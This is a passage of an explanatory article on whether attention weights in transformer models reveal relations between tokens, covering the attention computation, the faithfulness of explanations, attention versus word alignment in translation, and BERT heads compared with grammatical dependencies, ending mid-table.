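# Attention Weights as Explanations: What Key-Query Products Show About Relations Between Tokens

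## What does an attention layer compute, and what is read from it?

Attention is an operation in neural networks that lets the vector for one piece of text take in information from the vectors for other pieces. It is central to the transformer, the design behind most current language models. For each text, the network computes how much each piece takes from the others. This gives a number between 0 and 1 for each pair of words, which is the share that one word draws from the other. People find these numbers easy to read, and researchers have printed them as grids since 2014. They have often taken a large number as a sign that two words belong together, or that a word caused the model's output. Since 2019, other studies have tested whether the numbers support these conclusions.

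### The computation in one head

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original transformer, a translation model whose vectors have 512 entries. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector at every position. The vector at each position is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added there, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The stack alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions, and feed-forward layers, which transform the vector at each position separately.

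An attention layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel, each with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight per layer and described the layer as joining the heads' outputs end to end and multiplying the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as computing each head's output separately and adding them all to the residual stream, so researchers can study one head at a time. The original transformer has six encoder layers with one attention step each and six decoder layers with two, so a single pair of sentences yields 144 tables of weights. Anyone who reports "the attention" between two words has picked one of these tables or averaged several.

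Take one head, and write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector at position $i$. The head multiplies this vector by three matrices, which the model learned in training:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i.$$

The query $q_i$ stands for what position $i$ looks for, the key $k_i$ for what other positions match it on, and the value $v_i$ for what it passes on. To settle how much position $i$ draws from position $j$, the head takes the dot product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key (it multiplies the entries pair by pair and adds up the results) and divides by the square root of the key dimension $d_k$:

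$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^{\top} k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

This is the attention score. The division keeps the scale of the scores from growing with the length of the keys. If the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$, as *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) explains. With the 64-entry keys of the original transformer, a typical product would have a magnitude of about 8, and dividing by 8 would bring it to about 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this step, large products would push the next operation, the softmax, into a range where the model receives almost no training signal.

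The softmax turns a query's scores into positive shares that add up to 1. These are the attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_r \exp(s_{ir})}.$$

Finally, the head adds up the values in those proportions, $o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. It multiplies this sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

For example, suppose a token has the query (1, 2) and can attend to three tokens, A, B and C. The keys have two entries, so the head divides each query-key dot product by √2, about 1.41.

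| Token | Key | Product with (1, 2) | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 4 | 2.83 | 16.92 | 0.79 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.19 |
| C | (1, −1) | −1 | −0.71 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

If the three values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the head's weighted sum is about (0.81, 0.21), which is close to A's value. (The values here are of similar length. A large weight on a very short value can amount to little.)

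*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes the product of queries and keys as a measure of "pairwise compatibility, or similarity". "Compatibility" is the safer word, because the product also depends on the key's length and on which token supplies the query. B's key is closer to the query's direction than A's (the cosine of the angle is 0.89 for B and 0.80 for A), but A gets four times the weight because its key is longer. In terms of the residual stream, the product is $x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K x_j$, and nothing in training makes the matrix $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ symmetric, so one token's query can score highly against another token's key while the reverse score is low. A token's query also need not match its own key.

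So far all the tokens could belong to one text. When queries, keys and values come from the same sequence, the operation is self-attention. Cross-attention takes its queries from one sequence and its keys and values from another, as when each position in a translation queries the source sentence. The early translation model of Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, worked across two sentences in this way, but it computed its scores with a small neural network:

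$$e_{ij} = v^{\top} \tanh(W s_{i-1} + U h_j).$$

Here $s_{i-1}$ is the decoder's state just before it produces output word $i$, $h_j$ is the vector for source position $j$, and $v$, $W$ and $U$ are learned. The score is called additive because the network sums the two transformed vectors before applying tanh, whereas a transformer takes their dot product. The source vector $h_j$ serves as both key and value, so the model matches on the same vector it passes along. Vaswani and colleagues preferred the dot product mainly because it runs faster. It also helps interpretation because it splits exactly into a sum of terms, each pairing one part of the query-side vector with one part of the key-side vector, and later methods use this property. The tanh prevents such a split in the additive score. Both models pass their scores through a softmax, though, so the consequences of the softmax apply to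 both.

### What the softmax keeps and what it discards

Divide one of a query's weights by another and the denominator cancels, which leaves

$$\ln\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\alpha_{ik}} = s_{ij} - s_{ik}.$$

The log ratio of two weights equals the difference of their scores. In the example, A's weight is 4.11 times B's, and the logarithm of 4.11 is 1.41, the gap between their scores. So anyone who has the weights can recover the gaps between scores, but not the scores themselves. Adding 100 to every score, for example, leaves the weights unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) includes a short proof of the converse, that two sets of scores give the same weights only if they differ by a constant.

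Three equally poor matches therefore produce the same weights as three equally good ones, a third each. A weight of 0.79 shows that a key fitted the query better than the other keys did, but not whether it fitted well. Because the weights always sum to 1, the head must distribute them even when nothing in the text suits the query. If every key contains the same extra component, that component adds the same amount to each of a query's scores and has no effect on the weights. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) examines how attention shifts after researchers inject a concept into a model's internal vectors, and it can therefore ignore any part of the score change that is equal at all positions.

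The other consequence is that a token's weight depends on the scores of the other tokens. Removing A from the example leaves B's key and its score of 1.41 unchanged, but raises B's weight from 0.19 to 0.89. Changing A's score also changes B's weight. According to a formula in *Stop the Flip-Flop* (2026), a paper on text generation with diffusion models, raising one token's score by $\delta$ divides every other weight in the row by $1 + w(e^{\delta} - 1)$, where $w$ is the weight that the token had before. Raising A's score by 1 therefore lowers B's weight from 0.19 to 0.08. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that explaining why a head attended to one position may require explaining why it did not attend to the others. Weights are also harder to compare between texts of different lengths, since the average weight is 0.1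 over ten tokens and 0.001 over a thousand.

A mask partly determines which tokens can receive weight from a query. Models that generate text from left to right must not use later tokens to predict earlier ones, so causal masking sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. The first token's weight on itself is therefore always 1, whatever its query and key contain, and early tokens can receive weight from many more queries than late ones.

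Word order enters the product too. The original transformer added a position vector to each token's vector at the start. Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which Su, Lu and colleagues introduced in *RoFormer* (2021) and which Chen, Yue and colleagues, in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (2026), call a core component of modern transformers. The method groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. A dot product depends on the angle between two vectors, so the absolute positions drop out and only the distance between the tokens remains:

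$$q_m^{\top} k_n = x_m^{\top} W_Q^{\top} R_{n-m} W_K x_n,$$

where $R_{n-m}$ is the rotation for the distance from position $m$ to position $n$.

The effect can be large. The fastest pair turns by one radian per position. In the example, if A is one place before the querying token, this rotation lowers their product from 4 to about −0.36, although neither token's content has changed. The slowest pair in a 64-entry key turns by roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian per position, so distance barely affects its contribution. Su and colleagues also showed that an upper bound on the product tends to shrink as tokens move apart, which they thought desirable because distant words should have less connection. This makes the weights harder to interpret, because a high score may depend partly on what the two tokens are and partly on how close they are.

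### Positions and words

Attention grids usually label their rows and columns with words, which suggests that one word attends to another. That is a fair description of a transformer's first layer. By the middle layers, the vector at the position of "bank" contains information that earlier heads brought in from elsewhere in the sentence, and a head may attend to that position because of that information. The labels were imprecise even in the first grids, because each source vector in the model of Bahdanau and colleagues contained information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the words around its position.

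Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much information from different tokens is mixed in BERT, a 12-layer model whose tokens can attend in both directions. For 408 short examples, they computed how strongly each internal vector responds to small changes in each input token, as a share of its response to all of them. The median share for a position's own token fell from 30.6% after the first layer to 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. A position's own token was always the largest contributor in the first three layers, but another token outweighed it in 18% of cases by layer 6 and in 30% in the last two layers.

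The same paper also has evidence that internal vectors retain the identity of their input tokens despite the mixing. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from internal vectors back to input vectors and then looked up the nearest token in the sentence. Even in the last layer, this found the right token 93% of the time. The two results are compatible, because a token can remain identifiable in a vector that mostly responds to other things. Both figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Sensitivity to small changes is only a proxy for how much of a vector "comes from" a token, and picking the right token out of the 58 or so in a sentence is much easier than picking it out of a whole vocabulary. Recovering the token also doesn't show which part of the vector a given head responds to. Brunner and colleagues list a dozen earlier studies, including one by Vaswani and colleagues, that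 treated attention between mixtures as attention between words.

Kamath and colleagues found a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally", some heads copy information from "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", where it marks the name as an aunt's. When "Aunt" appears again, other heads attend back to "Sally" partly because of that mark. A grid would show the attention to "Sally" but not that the first "Aunt" had helped to cause it.

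### Three claims about attention weights

People rest three different claims on these numbers, and often slide from one to another.

The relation claim is that a large weight reveals a relation between two tokens, such as a verb and its object, a pronoun and the noun it refers to, or a word and its translation. Vaswani and colleagues made a cautious version of this claim after examining their model's attention patterns, the tables of weights for single heads. They wrote that many heads "appear to exhibit behavior related to the syntactic and semantic structure" of sentences. Their few examples are weak support because, with 144 tables per sentence pair, at least one is bound to look striking. Better evidence would compare the weights with an independent record of the relation, such as linguists' grammatical annotations, across many sentences that were not chosen for their attention patterns.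 The weights would also have to identify the relation better than a rule based only on distance, such as "always pick the previous word", because a head that does no better may only be tracking position.

The importance claim is that large weights mark the tokens that mattered most for the output. It goes back to Bahdanau and colleagues, who wrote that a weight reflects the importance of a source vector in generating the next word. A few pages later, describing their grids, they went further and referred to the importance of positions in the source sentence. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* still describes attention as letting a model weigh the importance of each input element. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) explained how the debate had understood the claim: the weights faithfully represent how responsible each input token is for a prediction.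 They were sceptical because a weight reflects only one point in the computation, where the vectors may already mix information from several tokens.

To test whether attention weights reflect importance, researchers remove or alter tokens and measure how much the output changes. If the weights do reflect importance, the output should change more for tokens with large weights than for tokens with small ones. The test is imperfect because a sentence with a token removed may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone.

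The mechanism claim is that an attention pattern describes a step in the model's computation. In a thin sense this is true by definition, since the head multiplies each value by its attention weight. But people usually also mean that the head fetches a particular kind of information from a particular position for a reason one can state, and that later layers use it. The weight alone does not establish this. Kamath and colleagues had earlier traced the completion "Sally" to attention on the token "Sally", and they say this was not a useful explanation because it left open why the model attended to that token and not another. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, still describe the field as lacking tools for that question. Good evidence for a mechanism would identify the properties in the query and key that produced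 the score, then show that changing those properties inside the model shifts both the attention and the output as predicted.

None of the claims implies the others. For example, a head could link verbs to their objects almost perfectly while its output had no effect on the rest of the model. The relation claim would then be true even though the importance claim was false.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

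The importance and mechanism claims are about what happened inside the model, and an explanation can convince readers while being wrong about that. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that much earlier work had conflated. An explanation is plausible to the degree that people find it convincing, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and trusts the prediction for reasons that played no part in it.

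An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, but learn nothing true about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality cannot measure faithfulness, because the judges don't know how the model reasons. If they did, they would not need the explanation. Human-made labels of the right answer cannot measure it either, since they reflect what people think the model should do. They also argue that a method that seems interpretable by design, as attention did to many people, has to pass the same tests as any other.

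These rules apply differently to the three claims. Human annotation is a proper test of the relation claim, that attention weights match relations people recognise. It is not evidence for the importance claim, because a grid of weights that matches a linguist's diagram is plausible, but the model may not have relied on those relations for its output.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe erasure tests for shaded-text explanations in general. Deleting the tokens marked as most relevant should change the decision, and deleting those marked as least relevant should not. They also point out that such explanations assume the parts of an input contribute independently. Attention fits that assumption badly, because deleting token A in the example more than quadruples B's weight.

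Jacovi and Goldberg also object to how researchers had used such tests. The usual paper found a counterexample and concluded that the method was unfaithful. But an explanation is simpler than the process it describes, so the two will differ on some input, and Jacovi and Goldberg think strictly faithful explanations will probably never be found. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. The same method might fail on question answering but be good enough for judging whether a film review is favourable.

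## Does attention in translation models match word alignment?

Machine translation is a good place to test whether attention weights show relations between tokens, because the field already had an independent record of which words are related. A word alignment links each word of a translation to the word or words it translates in the source sentence. Bilingual annotators can draw these links by hand, and since the early 1990s researchers have also computed them automatically. The researchers who introduced attention in 2014 presented its weights as a new kind of alignment. Detailed comparisons between attention weights and word alignments began in 2017.

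### Word alignment in statistical translation

The statistical systems that preceded neural translation learned from pairs of sentences in which nobody had marked which word translated which. The IBM models, which Brown and colleagues published in 1993, deal with this by estimating from the corpus how probable each word is as the translation of another (*Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing*, 2025).

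The simplest of these models starts by treating all links as equally likely. Suppose the corpus has only two sentence pairs, "la porte" with "the door" and "la clé" with "the key". At first "porte" is as likely to come from "the" as from "door". But "the" occurs in both pairs and divides its probability among three French words, while "door" divides its probability between only two, so the link between "porte" and "door" rises to a probability of 2/3 after one round of re-estimation and 0.74 after another. GIZA++, long the standard alignment program, implements the more elaborate IBM models, and fast-align, which is quicker, implements a simplified version of one of them. Researchers usually run these programs in both translation directions and merge the results.

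The standard measure of quality is the alignment error rate, or AER. Annotators mark some links as sure ($S$) and a wider set as possible ($P$, which includes all the sure ones). If $A$ is the set of links that a method proposes, then

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}.$$

Suppose a method proposes ten links. Annotators marked seven of these as sure and one more as possible, and they marked nine sure links in all. The method's AER is 1 − (7 + 8)/(10 + 9), or 21%, and lower is better. Most of the studies below use the same German-English test set, which has 508 sentence pairs and about 10,500 links, 91% of them sure.

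Alignment error rate (AER) is computed from links between words, so researchers have to convert attention weights into links first. They usually link each target word to the source word with the largest weight. This ignores how the remaining weight is distributed and gives every target word exactly one link, even where the annotators drew two or none.

### Attention as a soft alignment

In earlier neural translation models, an encoder compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and a decoder wrote the translation from it. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that this vector was a bottleneck, since it had to hold a sentence of fifty words in the same space as a sentence of five. Their encoder instead keeps one vector per source word, and the decoder uses attention to draw on these vectors each time it produces a word.

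"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" calls the small network that computes the scores an "alignment model" and interprets each weight as the probability that a given target word translates a given source word. The network was trained without any word alignments. This is possible because the weights are a smooth function of the network's parameters, so training the whole model to translate adjusts those parameters too.

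Bahdanau and colleagues compared English-to-French models with and without attention on 3,003 news sentences, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. They trained each model twice, once on sentences of up to 30 words and once on sentences of up to 50. With the 50-word limit, the attention model scored 26.75 on the whole test set and the model without attention scored 17.82. Even with the 30-word limit, the attention model scored 21.50. The model without attention got much worse as sentences grew longer, but the attention model with the 50-word limit did not, even on sentences of 50 words or more. After longer training, it reached 28.45. Moses, a statistical system, still scored higher on the whole test set, at 33.30, but the attention model was slightly ahead on sentences without unknown words (36.15 against 35.63).

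These scores are good evidence that attention helps translation, but they don't show that the weights are alignments. As evidence of alignment, Bahdanau and colleagues presented four grids of weights, one for an arbitrary sentence and three for randomly chosen sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown words. Most of the weight lay along the diagonal, as expected for two languages with similar word order. In one grid, the model had translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne". The largest weight for "zone" was on "Area", two words past the diagonal, and the largest weights for "économique" and "européenne" were on "Economic" and "European".

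In another grid, the model translated "the man" as "l'homme" and divided the attention weight for "l'" between "the" and "man". A conventional aligner would link "l'" only to "the", but the French word for "the" depends on the noun, so the model needs information about "man" before it can produce "l'". Bahdanau and colleagues counted this as an advantage of soft alignment. It is also an early sign that the most useful attention can differ from the most accurate alignment. They concluded that the alignments overall "agree well with our intuition", a judgement of plausibility based on a handful of sentences.

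*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) extended the practice to image captioning. It displayed the weights as bright patches on the photograph, with one picture for each word of the caption. When the model wrote "bird", for example, the bright patch was over the bird. Such pictures made attention familiar well outside translation as a way to show which parts of the input a network focused on.

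### Counting the matches

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, doubted that attention functions as word alignment, since a model translating a verb may also need the verb's subject and object to determine its meaning. They tested six translation models from the University of Edinburgh, measuring how often the source word with the largest attention weight was the one that fast-align had linked to the output word. They also measured the total attention weight on fast-align's links.

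| Direction | Largest weight matches fast-align | Weight on fast-align's links |
|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |

In the first five directions the match is fairly good, and it may be better than it looks, since fast-align makes many mistakes. Surprisingly, the German-to-English model matched poorly. In the example that Koehn and Knowles printed, all the weights seemed to be off by one position, yet the translation was good. Using that model's weights to pair words with their translations would have got nearly every word wrong. Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation, and they had seen equally large divergence with other training data.

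In *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, Ghader and Monz (2017) used human alignments instead. They trained two German-to-English models. The simpler one computes attention at each step without using earlier attention. In the other, called input-feeding, the decoder also receives the result of the previous attention step, which carries some information about where it attended before. The simpler model had an AER of 60% and the input-feeding model 37%, against 31% for GIZA++. The input-feeding model also translated the same sentences better, by about 3 BLEU points. These results are consistent with better alignment improving translation, but they do not establish it.

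Attention matched word alignment less closely for verbs than for nouns. When the input-feeding model was producing a noun, 68% of its attention fell on the source words that annotators had linked to it. For verbs the figure was only 49%, although annotators linked verbs to barely more source words than nouns (1.2 on average, against 1.1). The model's average prediction loss was nevertheless lower for verbs than for nouns, which suggests that departures from alignment are not simply mistakes. Ghader and Monz used a grammatical parser to see where the rest of the attention went. For verbs, adverbs (including negation) received 16% of this remaining attention, and auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects received 9% each. They concluded that a model has to attend to more than the aligned word to translate a verb correctly.

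That conclusion is reasonable but goes further than the evidence. Verbs may be easier to predict for other reasons, such as the English words already generated, and Ghader and Monz did not test whether altering the attention made verb predictions worse. A comma also seldom helps predict a verb, yet punctuation received 14% of the attention outside the aligned words for verbs and 16% for nouns.

### Which word does a row of weights belong to?

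At each step $i$, a decoder receives the previous word, $y_{i-1}$, and predicts the next one, $y_i$. The usual grid labels that step's row of weights with $y_i$. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) argued in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* that this label is often wrong. The model computes the weights before it has chosen $y_i$. If two good translations diverge at that step and their next words translate different source words, both get the same row of weights, which can't be the right alignment for both.

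They proposed to read the alignment of $y_i$ from the next row, at step $i+1$, when $y_i$ has become the input. The model and its weights stay exactly as they were, and only the labels on the rows move. Chen and colleagues tested this on transformers, averaging the cross-attention weights over the heads of one layer and merging the alignments from both translation directions:

| AER | Row read as output word | Row read as input word | GIZA++ |
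|---|---|---|---|
| German-English | 28.1% | 17.9% | 17.8% |
| French-English | 16.0% | 6.6% | 6.1% |
| Romanian-English | 30.9% | 23.9% | 26.0% |
| Chinese-English | 28.9% | 20.2% | 18.5% |

With the labels moved, plain attention weights aligned words about as well as GIZA++ on the three European language pairs. Much of the error in earlier alignments came from how researchers read the attention weights, though they had blamed the transformer's attention itself.

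The choice of layer matters at least as much. In the German-to-English model, matching each row to its input word gave an AER of 20.9% in the third of six layers but over 80% in the last two. Those last two layers attend to the source of the word the model is about to output, so their rows should be matched to the output word, as is usual. The fifth layer gave the best results with that matching. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues could recover the input word from the decoder's vector more than 98% of the time in every layer, but the output word at most 83.5% of the time, and the lower layers contained little information about it. Averaging the weights over all layers mixes rows that align with the input word and rows that align with the output word, and it raised the German-English AER from 17.9% to 45.5%.

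This suggests an explanation for the model that was off by one. If it consistently attended to the source of the word it had just written, a grid with the usual labels would be off by one row throughout, even if the underlying alignment were excellent. This is only a guess, since Chen and colleagues studied transformers and Koehn and Knowles studied an older design. It also doesn't explain why only one of the six Edinburgh models did this. The language pair can't be the whole reason, because Ghader and Monz's input-feeding model also translated from German to English and aligned tolerably well.

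The better alignments come from the weights at step $i+1$, but Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, pointed out that these weights can't have helped to choose $y_i$, because the model has already written it by then. They show which source word the model associates with a word it receives as input. That supports the relation claim, but someone who wants to know why the model wrote $y_i$ has to look at step $i$, where the alignments are worse.

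### Weights on the end of the sentence

Ferrando and Costa-jussà therefore looked closely at the errors in those worse alignments. They trained German-to-English transformers on 1.9 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament. In the best layer, the usual labels gave an AER of 47.7%, and reading rows by their input word gave 29.8%. (The corresponding figure for the usual labels in Chen and colleagues' German-to-English model was 33.3%, so results vary a good deal between implementations.)

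They sorted the errors into five groups. In the first three, the largest weight falls on the source sentence's final punctuation mark or the special marker that follows it. These groups cover ordinary words, words with no direct equivalent in the source, and the last pieces of words that the tokenizer split. In the fourth group, a function word such as "of" aligns with the content word that comes next, and the fifth contains all other mismatches. With the usual labels, the first three groups made up 60.6% of all errors.

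These weights can't measure importance, because a full stop would then be the most important word in the source. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a better explanation in the value vectors. The end marker's value vector had a length close to zero in every head, so a head that gives it most of the weight adds almost nothing to the decoder's vector. That vector already contains information about the translation so far, so the next word then depends mainly on the words already written. Of five models trained from different random starts, four used the end marker in this way, and the fifth used the final punctuation mark.

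To check this, they added a little noise to the source words and measured how much the probability of the next output word varied, then did the same for the words already written. In the phrase "ladies and gentlemen", "gentlemen" depended heavily on the earlier English words, since the model hardly needs the German once it has written "ladies and". When producing "gentlemen", the model also placed much of its attention on the end of the source sentence. "By" after "begin" and "for" after "thanking" behaved in the same way. In contrast, the first piece of the surname "Burtone" depended almost entirely on the source, since nothing in the earlier English could predict it. Across the test set, more than half of the attention went to the end of the source sentence for 49.1% of prepositions, but for only 6.8% of numbers.

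An apparent alignment error may therefore be an accurate sign that the model is taking little from the source at that step. Ferrando and Costa-jussà say the model uses these tokens to regulate how much the source contributes. The near-zero values make this convincing as a description of the arithmetic. But they did not move attention away from the end marker during translation to see whether the source then gained influence, and they studied only one language pair.

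The remaining weights still contained alignment information. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà ignored the end of the sentence and took the largest weight among the other source words, the AER fell from 47.7% to 39.3% with the usual labels, and from 29.8% to 23.5% with the input labels. So even at steps where the model relies mostly on its own earlier words, it often gives some attention to the right source word.

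### Training attention to align

Attention can also be trained to match word alignment. Liu, Utiyama and colleagues (2016) ran GIZA++ and fast-align over the training data and used the resulting alignments as targets for the attention weights. Ghader and Monz report that this improved translation somewhat, but that other groups had mixed results. One group saw clear gains on online shopping text, which contains many unfamiliar product names, and little gain elsewhere. Ghader and Monz thought their own results explained this, because nouns benefit from attention that stays on the aligned word, while for verbs such training would draw attention away from useful context.

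Garg, Peitz and colleagues (2019) limited the pressure to a single head in the second-to-last layer of a transformer. During training, the model received an additional penalty of the form

$$\mathcal{L}_a = -\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} \hat{A}_{ij} \log S_{ij},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of target words, $\hat{A}_{ij}$ is the share of target word $i$ that the reference alignment assigns to source word $j$, and $S_{ij}$ is the head's attention weight. The penalty is small when the head puts its weight on the reference links. According to Chen and colleagues, translation quality did not suffer, and with GIZA++ alignments as the reference the German-English AER was 16.0%, better than the 17.8% of GIZA++ itself.

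A head trained to match word alignments aligns words well, but its weights are a poor explanation of how the model translates. If a model trained only to translate attends to the aligned words, that is evidence about what translation requires, whereas a match in a head penalised for attending elsewhere shows only that the training worked. The head of Garg and colleagues also has access to the complete translation when it aligns, including words that the model would not yet have written while translating. Ferrando and Costa-jussà set such methods aside because trainable additions and outside alignments make them less interesting for interpretation.

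Chen and colleagues froze a finished translation model and attached an alignment module with its own queries and keys but no values. They trained the module on alignments they had read from the model's attention. Its German-English AER was 15.4%, the best in their comparison. Because the module has no values, it passes nothing to the translation model, so its weights identify related words very well but have no influence on which words the model prefers. The weights can still be useful outside the model. When Chen and colleagues used them to decide where to insert translations from a dictionary, BLEU for German to English rose from 32.3 to 34.8, compared with 33.7 when they used attention in the ordinary way.

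### Alignment heads in language models

Most of this work concerns translation models with cross-attention, and attention is no longer needed for word alignment. *OmniAlign* (2026), a dedicated aligner, reaches an AER of 8.5% on a Chinese-English test set, and 12.6% when its developers join fifty sentence pairs into one long input. Language models translate without cross-attention. The source sentence and the translation are parts of one text, so any alignment has to appear in self-attention, among hundreds of heads.

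Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Token Alignment Heads*, found that every language model they examined has heads that link each translated token to its source token. These heads are a small fraction of the total, and largely the same ones serve different language pairs. Removing them sharply reduced translation quality, while removing other heads at random had little effect. During training, the number of alignment heads grew quickly, levelled off, and then shrank. The removal test goes beyond the older alignment studies because it connects the heads that match alignments to the model's output. But removing a head removes everything it does, so the test can't show that losing the alignment caused the drop in quality.

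*AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) uses such heads in a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. Google's Gemma 4 model drafts a few words of translation, and the system accepts them only up to the point where the attention peak moves to source words that it has not yet received in full. The fast software that runs the model never stores the attention weights, so the system captures the queries and keys and recomputes the weights it needs.

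To choose the heads, they asked another language model, GPT-5-mini, for word alignments and counted how often each head's largest weight among the source words fell on the right one. For English to German, the best eight heads together were right 90.4% of the time, and all 336 heads together 68.5%. The results for Chinese and Italian were similar. These figures measure agreement with another model's alignments, so they aren't directly comparable with the AERs above. The better alignments also didn't lead to better translations. With all 336 heads, translation quality was about the same and the system was only slightly slower.

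Even in the chosen heads, the source sentence received only 17% of the attention on average, while 81% went to other parts of the prompt, such as the instructions and the translation so far. The alignment appears only when one ignores the rest of the prompt and compares how much attention each source word receives. A plain grid of the whole prompt would give a very different impression of what these heads attend to.

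Another approach is to find the heads that matter for translation and then check whether they align words. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, did this for Meta's Llama 2, using prompts that ask for the translation of a single word. They replaced each head's activity with its activity on a similar prompt that did not ask for a translation, and measured how much the score of the correct answer changed. Fewer than 5% of heads had much effect. Some of these attended mainly to the source word, but others attended to the name of the target language or to neighbouring tokens, so a head can evidently matter for translation without aligning words. Because each prompt contained only one word to translate, the experiment couldn't show whether the heads that attended to the source word would pick the right word out of a sentence.

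Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) studied whole-sentence translation in *Translation Heads*, and their result seems to conflict with that of Liu and colleagues. They gave models five example translations followed by a new sentence, then spoiled the examples by either pairing the source sentences with unrelated ones or mixing the target languages. They restored one head at a time to its normal activity and measured how far the correct translation recovered. About 1% of heads accounted for most of the recovery, with largely separate groups for choosing the language and preserving the meaning. In the one model where they made the comparison, a small Qwen model, this 1% did not include the token alignment heads of Liu and colleagues.

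Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the different aims of the two searches, which is plausible given the design of their test. The normal and spoiled prompts contain the same sentence to translate and differ only in their examples. A head that just looks up the matching source word may behave much the same in both, so restoring it would change little even if the model could not translate without it.

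## Do attention heads track grammar and other known relations?

Word alignment links words across two languages. Linguists have also annotated relations within a single text, such as those between a verb and its object or a pronoun and the noun it refers to. In 2018 and 2019, researchers began to compare these annotations with self-attention, one head at a time. Most studied BERT or the encoders of translation models. Others soon ran the same comparison on protein models, where the relation is physical and laboratories can measure it.

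### How the test works

The usual annotation for grammar is a dependency parse. It links every word except the main one to a parent word and names the relation. In "the cat chased a small mouse", the parent of "mouse" is "chased", and the relation is direct object. (Linguists call the parent the "head", a term best avoided here.)

To test whether an attention head tracks direct objects, researchers take a corpus of parsed sentences and count how often the head gives its largest weight from an object to its verb. That fraction is the head's accuracy for the relation. They also test from verb to object, because the two weights can differ. Researchers train nothing at this stage, so high accuracy can't come from a classifier that learned the grammar itself.

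To see whether a head does more than track position, researchers compare it with a fixed-offset baseline, which always picks the word at the same distance. For direct objects, the best offset is two words to the left. Starting from "mouse", it correctly picks the verb in "chased a mouse" but picks "a" in "chased a small mouse".

The test also reports only the best of many heads. The standard version of BERT has 144 heads, and each is tested in both directions, which gives 288 attempts per relation. If each attempt were an independent guesser that is right 40% of the time, the best of the 288 would score about 54% on average on 100 examples and about 41% on 10,000. Reporting only the best head therefore inflates the score substantially for rare relations and slightly for common ones. Choosing the head on one set of sentences and scoring it on another removes this inflation.

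### Grammar and coreference in BERT

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran this test on newspaper text from the *Wall Street Journal*. Where BERT had split a word into pieces, they added up the weights to the pieces and averaged the weights from them. They ignored the separator tokens, which attract much of BERT's attention. Some of their results:

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed offset |
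|---|---|---|
| Particle and verb ("gave up") | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| Determiner and noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Possessor and noun | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Adjective and noun | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Noun and noun ("stock market") | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject and verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |

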